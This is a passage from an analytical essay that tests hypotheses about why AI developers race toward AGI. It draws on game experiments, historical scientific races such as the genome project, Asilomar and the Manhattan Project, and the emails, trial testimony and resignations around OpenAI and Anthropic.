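| Exactly 150 | €15 if the group has just enough | €0.95 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.50 | €0.95 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.75 | €0.95 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.50 | €0.95 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.15 | €0.95 | 0% |

Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI model becomes uncontrollable, which is a serious problem for the shared-danger hypothesis. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, both companies know exactly where the risk begins. If they don't, each small advance adds only a little danger and brings its developer a definite gain. The companies can then cross the threshold together even though each fears the consequences.

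Uncertainty about the size of the damage reduces cooperation much less than uncertainty about where the threshold lies. In their earlier *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups who knew the threshold still cooperated when they did not know how bad crossing it would be. AI company leaders could therefore disagree about whether a rogue system would be damaging or catastrophic and still hold back together. Agreement on which test result should make them stop would matter more.

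Getting closer to AGI might make the threshold easier to locate. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of a warning that narrows down the threshold partway through a game. They put 240 people in groups of six and used rules similar to Milinski's. If a group failed, each player was certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

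If the target is taken to be $120 for every group, 90 percent of the groups that knew the target would have reached it, compared with 30 percent of those that stayed uncertain. The figure was 40 percent for groups given the vague warning and 70 percent for those given the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 percent was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of the groups that received the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

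A warning about AI would probably be less precise. An evaluation might show that a model can break into a well-defended network, but not how many more months of training would make it impossible to control. Talking may help somewhat. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which non-binding pledges greatly improved groups' chances of reaching a known target. But when the target is uncertain, people tend to pledge less than they propose for the group and then pay less than they pledged.

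In these climate games, a player who let others pay for safety kept a few more euros or dollars but could not use them to overtake anyone, and there was no prize for taking the lead. The games therefore test whether fear can get people to cooperate when rivalry is weak, and many groups still failed.

### Games about AI itself

Framing a game as an AI race makes it more relevant to the dispute, but participants may also bring in their own ideas about AI. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, being behind pushed people towards unsafe choices. This contrasts with the patent races. Followers in Kassab and Xie's experiment invested least, perhaps because catching up cost money that they would probably lose. Skipping precautions is a cheaper way to catch up, so a trailing AI developer might spend less on research than the leader and still be more dangerous.

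Researchers can also have language models play such games thousands of times at little cost. This is a good way to find out how AI agents would negotiate or compete on a company's behalf, but it is poor evidence of what executives would do, because a model has no company to lose and was probably trained on a lot of writing about prisoner's dilemmas and arms races. Changing a few words in its instructions may also change its choices.

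In role-playing exercises, people act as governments or AI companies and respond to events over several hours. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, over four years. Races were often destabilising in the sessions. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

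A role-playing exercise can bring out moves that a simple game leaves out, such as stealing a rival's model or asking a government to intervene. It is weaker evidence about causes because nobody randomly assigned teams to scenarios where AGI was near or distant. If most teams race, the reason could be the short timeline, the facilitators' rules about what AI can do, or the participants' assumption that they are supposed to race. Facilitators also choose which patterns to report. A better test would run the same scenario with many groups, telling a random half that AGI was three turns away and the rest that it was twelve. People who did not know what each group had been told would then count the broken agreements.

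### From students to executives

The laboratory stakes are tiny. In Dal Bó's games, a student who cheated a cooperative partner gained at most 17.5 cents. Larger sums might make people more careful, or might tempt those who wouldn't bother to cheat for so little. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to hold outside the laboratory than its size. A shorter future probably makes cooperation harder for companies too, but the fall from 37 to 27 percent can't be used to estimate how many agreements they would break.

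Participants also learn by playing repeatedly, whereas AI companies may go through the approach to AGI only once. In the earlier experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, between 10 and 37 percent of people cooperated even in the last round of their first game, and that rate usually fell with practice. Company leaders might therefore cooperate for longer than experienced players do, although they have had more time to think and have advisers who know the theory.

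These experiments have a more basic limit, because experimenters set the payoffs and explain them to everyone. A student in a patent-race experiment knows that the loser gets nothing and that the other player knows this too. An AI executive has to guess whether second place will be worthless or merely less profitable, and whether rivals think the same. Experiments can show how people tend to behave when they face a last round or a winner-takes-all prize, but not whether Altman or Amodei believes he faces either one.

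## Older races in science and industry

Scientists and companies have long raced for much larger stakes than students can win in laboratory experiments. Some of them had little or nothing to sell, so their records help separate the wish to be first from the wish for money, although being first in science also brings jobs and grants.

### Rushing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually can't see how far their rivals have got, and the first team to publish gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to test whether competition lowers the quality of research.

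Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality. To estimate each project's potential, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each of 20,434 newly solved structures. They used only facts that a researcher could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rankings, so it is a rough guide to the prize that scientists expected.

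Hill and Stein then compared projects near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th):

- About 10 percent of the high-potential projects were in a race with another team, compared with 6 percent of the low-potential ones.
- Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner. The low-potential ones typically took 1.8 years from data collection to deposit.
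- The high-potential structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. A drop of that size would take an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Allowing for the size and complexity of the protein reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth, so any extra difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of it. The same scientist also did worse work on high-potential proteins than on others, so the effect was not mainly due to careless scientists choosing the most promising projects.

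Structural genomics groups provide a better check because they have less interest in being first. They receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. They took slightly longer over promising proteins than over less promising ones. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but much less steeply than it did for other scientists. Comparing the two groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened high-potential projects by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

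They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, who imagined having promising early results. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same problem expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions. The scientists therefore expected to save a lot of time with little loss of care, which looks optimistic given the quality of the structures they actually deposit.

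This is good evidence that people cut corners to be first even when they are not trying to win customers. It does not show that they cut more corners as the finish gets closer, because potential measures the size of the prize, not how close the finish is. The prize is also modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that teams that lose such a race are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, and concludes that the contests are not winner-take-all. If scientists rush for a prize this small, AI developers who expect a decisive advantage could be under far more pressure.

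The damage is easier to undo in biology, however. Other researchers eventually replaced most of the poor structures with better ones, at an estimated cost of billions of dollars. The damage from an AI system that had escaped its developer's control might not be repairable.

### Credit or commerce as a reason for secrecy

*For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared surveys of academic scientists from 1966 and 1998. Both asked scientists how worried they were that someone else would publish their current research first, and how safe they felt discussing it with others doing similar work. The table shows the percentage who were at least slightly worried and the percentage who did not feel safe talking to everyone.

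| Field | Worried, 1966 | Worried, 1998 | Secretive, 1966 | Secretive, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% | 55% | 87% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% | 48% | 64% |

Universities became much more commercial between the two surveys. From 1980, American law made it easier for them to patent inventions from federally funded research, and their income from licences grew. But almost half of the scientists were already guarded in 1966, before most of this happened. Fear of being beaten doesn't explain the whole increase in secrecy either, because in physics secrecy rose by 16 percentage points while that fear stayed the same.

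Hong and Walsh compared competition and commercial interests as motives for secrecy, using the 1998 answers of 143 scientists. Each step up a four-point scale of worry about being beaten multiplied the odds of a more secretive answer by 2.2, or by about 11 from no worry to great worry. Applying for a patent made no detectable difference. Industry funding multiplied the odds by 6.4, but only about one scientist in 20 had any, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they filled in missing answers. Scientists who worked with colleagues in industry seemed, if anything, more open.

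Competition for credit was the better predictor, especially in biology, where each step up in worry multiplied the odds by about 4.5. But the survey covered each person only once, so it can't show whether the worry or the secrecy came first. Scientists who keep quiet about a valuable result may worry more about losing it. The questions also covered only conversations with rivals, which are one kind of openness.

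This weakens the assumption that an AI company that hides its methods must be protecting sales. Researchers may keep quiet because they want to be first, and a company that hires them could become secretive before it has a product. But wanting to be first differs from believing in AGI. It was common among mathematicians in 1966, who had no reason to expect that one proof would end mathematics.

### Companies that race and companies that don't

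Economists often illustrate patent-race theory with two drug companies trying to patent the same molecule. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, checked whether drug companies behave this way. Ten large American and European companies gave the researchers confidential records covering about 20 years of spending on individual research programmes, such as a search for drugs against high blood pressure. Together the companies accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research.

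If the companies were racing, each should have spent more on a programme when its rivals did. But a promising discovery could also lead them all to spend more at the same time without any of them reacting to the others. Cockburn and Henderson allowed for this partly by tracking the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year, which they assumed would alert the whole industry. They found little or no connection between a company's spending and its rivals'. In *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection from Britain's Office of Health Economics, Cockburn reports that a company's spending depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before.

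Cockburn and Henderson also found that one company's success seemed to help its rivals rather than leave less for them to find. A company whose rivals produced 10 percent more important patents per dollar than average was about 2 percent more productive, probably because companies learned from each other's results. Cockburn attributes the lack of racing to the many prizes in drug research, which mean that second place is often worth having. For example, at least 12 companies brought versions of one type of blood-pressure drug to market or came close to it.

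The evidence covers drug discovery but not later testing, where companies may behave differently. It also fits a race in which followers give up because the leader is too far ahead, as Cockburn acknowledges. But it suggests that ordinary commercial rivalry doesn't automatically make companies match each other's spending. If AI developers do react to each other's every move, their market must differ from drug discovery in some way.

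The difference may be how quickly customers switch suppliers. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the computer disk drive industry, where the company with the densest storage could take significant market share from the rest. He found that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern remained after he allowed for technological opportunity, limits on financing and companies entering or leaving the industry. It was weaker where companies made drives for their own computers or where many new companies were entering, both cases in which any one rival mattered less.

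The economist Jennifer Reinganum proposed one explanation, which Lerner's results support. Suppose the leader earns $10 million a year from its drive and a better one would earn $15 million. The leader would gain only $5 million a year by introducing it, because the new drive would replace its old one. A follower that earns $2 million a year would gain $13 million. The follower therefore has more reason to hurry, as long as neither can be sure when the other will succeed. In the laboratory patent races, by contrast, followers invested the least, but players in those races earned nothing from being ahead until they won.

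The forum post *Is AI like disk drives?* raises the question of whether AI has similar payoffs. Doctorow's example of gadget makers who could change chatbot providers with a click suggests that it does. If so, companies could rapidly leapfrog each other even if no one believed that AGI would end the race. However, disk drives could not help to design their successors, so a lead in that industry did not tend to grow as a lead in AI might through recursive self-improvement.

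### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a public effort by laboratories in six countries, began in 1990 and aimed to finish reading human DNA in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera, that planned to finish by 2001. The public project's leaders soon moved their own target date up to 2003. In March 1999 they promised a rough draft covering 90 percent of the genome by the following spring.

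Celera planned to sell access to its human genome database. The public laboratories had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to publish new DNA sequences within 24 hours, and they kept doing so throughout the race, although Celera could download and use the results. John Sulston, who led the British part of the work, writes in *The Common Thread* (2002) that he wanted above all to keep the genome free for everyone. Publishing daily served that goal even when it helped Celera, because no company could easily claim ownership of sequences that were already public.

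The nearness hypothesis predicts less sharing near the finish, but the public team continued to share everything. Relations between the two teams still got worse. They discussed combining their data at the end of 1999, but the talks failed. In a February 2000 letter, the public team objected that Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for several years. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, gave the letter to the press. Celera was meanwhile working well with a public laboratory in Berkeley on the fruit fly genome, which they published together that March. Celera could therefore cooperate on a genome that had little commercial value compared with the human genome.

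The race ended in an arranged tie. Ari Patrinos, a US Department of Energy official, got Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the American public project, to meet at his home, and on 26 June 2000 they announced their drafts together at the White House. The two teams still published separately the following February and went on arguing. In 2002 Sulston and two colleagues wrote that Celera's result had depended heavily on public data, and Celera's scientists disputed this. Both drafts had many gaps, as one would expect from Hill and Stein's work, and the public team worked until 2003 to fill them.

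Commercial terms were the main obstacle to merging the data, but the public team raced even though it had no product to sell. Its scientists wanted to be first partly because they distrusted what a rival would do with the result. Cowen attributes a similar motive to the leaders of AI companies, but the prize in the earlier race was much smaller than AGI. The first team to finish could not have stopped the other from finishing, and a government that funded one of the teams could help arrange a tie.

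### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg held back after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten others, including several competitors in the new field, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

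Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere respected the request. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal rules in 1976.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best historical case for the shared-danger hypothesis, because competing scientists gave up work that could have made them famous. It was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments, scientists could keep working on safer ones, and they knew a conference was coming, so they were not giving up the work indefinitely. Perhaps most importantly, Paul Berg was afraid of his own experiment, whereas an AI leader who trusts only his own company wants other companies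 to stop.

The scientists also gave up relatively little money, because the method's commercial value was still uncertain, although Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause. By 1977 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. That year a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. The researchers blamed confusion about whether it had been approved, destroyed the results and repeated the work. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial competition was one of the pressures that led officials to relax the rules in the following years, though many scientists had also come to think the risk was lower than they had feared.

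A shared fear produced a short, limited pause while the prize was small, but we can't tell from this case whether the pause would have lasted if the prize had been large. The danger was also spread differently. Laboratory workers would probably have fallen ill first, but most victims of an epidemic would have been people with no part in the research. Any scientist who held back therefore did so partly for the sake of others, which may be harder for company executives with investors to satisfy.

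### A race that continued without its rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, mainly because they feared a German bomb. German officials had decided by the middle of 1942 against an industrial programme to make one, but the Americans did not know this and sped up. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

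The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of that year, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could come afterwards. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. They tested the bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after the surrender.

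Nobody at Los Alamos was trying to increase revenue, so commercial motives can't explain this, but the project's spending did create pressure to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the government's wartime production, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could face similar pressure even if its strongest competitor dropped out.

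The project's leaders also had more than one opponent in mind. A committee overseeing the work discussed a Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, testified in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge, so he still had a rival when the first race ended. An AI executive who justifies speed by pointing to a competitor could likewise name another competitor, as Amodei did when he cited authoritarian powers. A better test of the justification would be whether a company slows down when the rival it has named falls behind.

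The Manhattan Project differs most from AI development in who could decide to stop. A government at war ran the project, and Rotblat's departure did not slow it. Officials could also argue that more soldiers would die with each week of delay. Executives of AI companies are freer to delay a model, and unlike governments at war, they can talk to their rivals about delaying together.

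## What insiders say and what private documents show

Rotblat described his colleagues' motives from memory, 40 years after they built the bomb. A lawsuit between OpenAI's founders has already revealed private emails and diary notes from the company's first years.

A private note that makes its author look bad is strong evidence of a motive, because the author wasn't writing to impress anyone. Emails are somewhat weaker, since people write them to persuade each other. Witnesses under oath risk punishment for lying, but the main witnesses in this case also had billions of dollars at stake. People who resign in protest give up a salary, though they write their resignation statements for the public. Anonymous sources lose little by exaggerating, and readers can't check what they say.

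### The founders' emails, 2015 to 2018

Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 to propose the project that became OpenAI. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence.

They saw DeepMind, which Google owned, as their rival. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

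OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, so Musk's alarm had little to do with lost revenue. The bidding for researchers fits the commercial hypothesis better, because companies compete for scarce engineers whatever they believe about AGI.

The emails are harder to interpret as evidence on the nearness hypothesis. The founders thought AGI was further off than AI leaders do now, but not remote. Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, thought there might be enough computing power for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four. In the same message he proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's chips. So Sutskever wanted a decisive lead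 when he thought AGI might be six to eight years away. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a large enough prize ends cooperation long before the finish.

But leaders' distrust did not stop the kinds of cooperation that required less sacrifice. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a joint paper on learning from human judgements in 2017, when OpenAI's founders were privately worrying about a dictatorship under Hassabis. That July, Sutskever's list of the week's good news included DeepMind's use of an algorithm that OpenAI had published.

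Sutskever also linked nearness to secrecy more directly than anyone else in the emails. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a blog post by Scott Alexander about the dangers of releasing AI openly. Sutskever replied that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk agreed. The nearness hypothesis predicts this, but Sutskever's reason was that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware might use the published science to build an unsafe AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes".

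OpenAI's early openness was therefore partly a way of competing for staff. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, gave a competitive reason for ending it. He warned Musk that if a lab couldn't afford to compete seriously with Google, publishing would only help Google "for free." An outsider who saw a company stop publishing could not tell which of these reasons explained the decision.

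The same day, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. This sounds like the shared-danger hypothesis, but Brockman was listing ways to keep the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". He also wrote that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a body meant to help companies work together on responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". If rivals see an offer of cooperation as a bid for prestige, a shared fear may not be enough to make them cooperate.

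In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that rapid progress by its video-game bots had made some staff worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. The nearness hypothesis is about this kind of change in belief, but Zilis did not mention whether it changed how those staff felt about rivals.

### Control and money in 2017

During talks in 2017 about a for-profit version of OpenAI, fear of AGI seemed to make Sutskever and Brockman less willing to accept Musk's terms, and the prospect of money seemed to make them more willing. Musk wanted initial control of the new company. On 20 September the two wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and pointed out that Musk himself feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier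 because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions".

Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman made a firm commitment to stay. They had risked losing their largest donor in an argument about who would control a technology that did not yet exist, which is fairly strong evidence that they took AGI seriously.

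Brockman's private notes make his motives less clear. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a September 2017 entry in which Brockman called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Refusing Musk therefore suited Brockman financially as well as protecting AGI from one man's control. Sutskever may have weighed these motives differently, but only Brockman's diary is available. Local News Matters, which covered the trial, dates the $1 billion question to August instead. If that is right, Brockman was thinking about his own fortune before he objected to Musk's control.

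Musk's lawyers and OpenAI have both quoted selectively from Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017. The lawyers used passages suggesting that Brockman knew it would be a lie to promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives longer extracts, though it also leaves parts out, and argues that Brockman and Sutskever had been discussing a promise they then refused to make. Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, but the journalist Kahn (2026), in *Musk's court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light*, accidentally changed the meaning by printing "warm to steal".

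In the same notes, Brockman proposed a test of Musk's beliefs. He wrote that Musk was not going to risk his own money or give up on Mars, but if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything, then why not?" Cowen later made a similar argument that spending reveals more than talk. But Musk may have kept his money because he doubted OpenAI rather than AGI. By December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year.

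The people in these talks could not work out each other's motives. In the September email, Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked closely with Altman for almost two years, told him that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had also only just noticed how much money was affecting their own judgement, so a leader can sincerely deny a commercial motive and still be wrong.

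### What the trial added

Before the trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, Brockman admitted in a deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*, 2026). In court he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He explained that the diary entry meant $1 billion would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His admission that money mattered is more convincing than his claim that it came second, because only the admission hurt his case.

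Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports his account of a "hair-raising moment" when the founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died. According to Altman, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. This testimony helped Altman's defence and matched his "ring of power" post from the month before. But notes that Zilis sent Musk in August 2017 support his general point about founders opposing control by one person. She reported that for Brockman and Sutskever "*The* non-negotiable" was an agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

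Musk told the court that he expected AGI "as soon as next year". He also admitted that his company xAI had partly trained its Grok model on answers from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Kahn summarises Musk's excuse as "everyone does it". The admission was against Musk's interest, so it is good evidence of what xAI did, but it is poor evidence of its motive, because copying a rival's model saves money as well as time.

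The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the first companies to reach AGI might control most of the world's economic activity, and that stakes this large "may lead to safety being a secondary consideration". In cross-examination he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI. Russell was explaining incentives rather than reporting what he had seen executives do.

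The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after less than two hours. According to Semafor, it found that he had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of the founders' motives was true. The lawsuit was also part of the rivalry. Kahn had long assumed that Musk wanted to scare off OpenAI's investors and make embarrassing documents public. Lawyers looking for embarrassing documents have little reason to use a friendly email to a competitor, so the published record probably makes the founders look more hostile and greedy than they were.

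### People who left

Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, most recently leading safety work. In January 2025 he wrote that AI companies were "stuck in a really bad equilibrium". He said that even if one company wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, and this pushed all of them to go faster. His description fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies race because they expect others to, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma. His description does not depend on any company wanting to harm a rival.

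OpenAI doesn't respond to Adler in Nolan (2025), *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, but Altman commented the same day on DeepSeek, which had just released a model that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Adler had described this kind of acceleration, though a company in any fast-moving market might have done the same.

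Other people who left OpenAI blamed commercial pressure more directly. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling highly capable AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Adler, who worked there in the same years, emphasised fear of what rivals might do. Leike was describing how OpenAI used its own staff and attention, which he could observe directly, while Adler was partly describing other companies, whose actions he had to infer.

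Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to CTV News, he said Anthropic was doing this despite understanding the danger because its staff "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so think they have to build the technology themselves.

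If Coxon is right, fear of AI makes Anthropic race because its staff fear other companies' AI more than their own. Coxon describes among ordinary employees the same distrust that Cowen attributes to the leaders. Anthropic's reasoning supports part of Coxon's account. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to stop development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. But a company can also use this argument to justify a decision it made for commercial reasons, and Coxon's post can't rule that out.

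Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, but Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, replied on X that he agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but considered the risk from current models low. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making an AI more capable than people obey its creators. He was speaking for himself, and his admission is hard to dismiss as advertising. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* notes that the resignation was awkward for a company that has made responsible development part of its identity.

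Coxon is an unusual critic because he worked on making models more capable, whereas Adler and Leike worked on safety and might have been expected to want more of it. He also left when a job at Anthropic was especially attractive, as the company was preparing to go public. But people who leave and speak out are still a poor sample of employees. Those who think the company is handling the race well have less reason to resign, and people who leave for a better salary are unlikely to write about it.

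A company may also become less willing to slow down because its most worried employees keep leaving, even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. The company's shift would look like a response to approaching AGI, even though staff turnover caused part of it.

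### Books and investigations

Cowen's account of the distrust between Amodei, Altman and Musk draws on Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). Technology executives have been fighting over the dangers of AI for a decade or more, according to the summary in NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026). The emails confirm that the quarrel is this old, and show that Musk feared Hassabis and that Musk's co-founders came to fear Musk. They contain much less about Amodei, so the evidence for his distrust of the others comes more from later accounts.

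In 2025 Kokotajlo said that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and use Google's lead to make it safe, but that Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they didn't trust him with so much power. If so, distrust ended a lead that might have let Google be more cautious. But this account was given in hindsight and may simplify the quarrel. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* also notes that Kokotajlo was referring to the leaked emails, so he doesn't independently confirm them, and the emails themselves establish the fears of OpenAI's founders but not Hassabis's plans.

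The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, draws on documents and private conversations. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that people close to Altman privately doubted whether he could be trusted to lead such a powerful technology. The documents include memos by Sutskever, Amodei and other OpenAI staff, which the reporters describe as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

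These memos deserve more weight than the private doubts because named people wrote them before the article existed. A month later, Sutskever also confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he added that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Altman denied being dishonest. Sutskever and Amodei later founded competing companies, so they now have an interest in how people see Altman, though Sutskever did not have one when he wrote his memo.

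The complaints are mostly about honesty and management, and could have arisen in any industry. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and mentioned concerns about his candour and his resistance to board oversight. This suggests that some of the rivalry between AI companies began as personal distrust, which neither short timelines nor money fully explains. Belief that AGI is near could still have made the distrust worse, since a colleague's dishonesty matters more if he may soon control the most powerful technology in the world.

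Some recollections can be checked against documents. For instance, Page Hedley's account of Brockman's interest in raising money is consistent with Brockman's 2017 notes.

### What other employees think

Brockman's January 2018 email gives another reason to be cautious about what insiders say in public. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people had a "very large appetite" for investing. The founders may have believed everything they said, but they had also used their mission to attract staff. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the announcement, which promised to benefit humanity as a whole, was "to attract top talent".

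A confidential survey of a broad sample of employees would avoid some of these problems. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites covered mostly academics, who don't decide what a company shares with its rivals. More than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed the July 2026 petition for deliberate pacing, but it leaves out those who disagreed or were afraid to sign, and a signature doesn't show when the person expects AGI.

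To test whether believing AGI is near makes developers less willing to cooperate, researchers would have to ask the same employees when they expect AGI and what they would give up for a joint delay. A low response rate could skew the results, because the most worried employees might be the most eager to answer. A single survey could also mislead, since people who expect AGI soon may have been unusually competitive, or unusually cautious, before they joined. A better test would survey the same people again after a large jump in AI capability, to see whether those who now expected AGI sooner had also changed their minds about working with rivals.

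## What developers have promised to do about rivals

Several AI companies have put in writing what they would do if a rival got close to AGI, released a dangerous model or slowed down. These promises are weak evidence of a willingness to cooperate, because a company gives up little until it has to keep them. Changes to the wording are more informative, because someone had to decide that the old version no longer suited the company.

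### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two years before it sold its first commercial product. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

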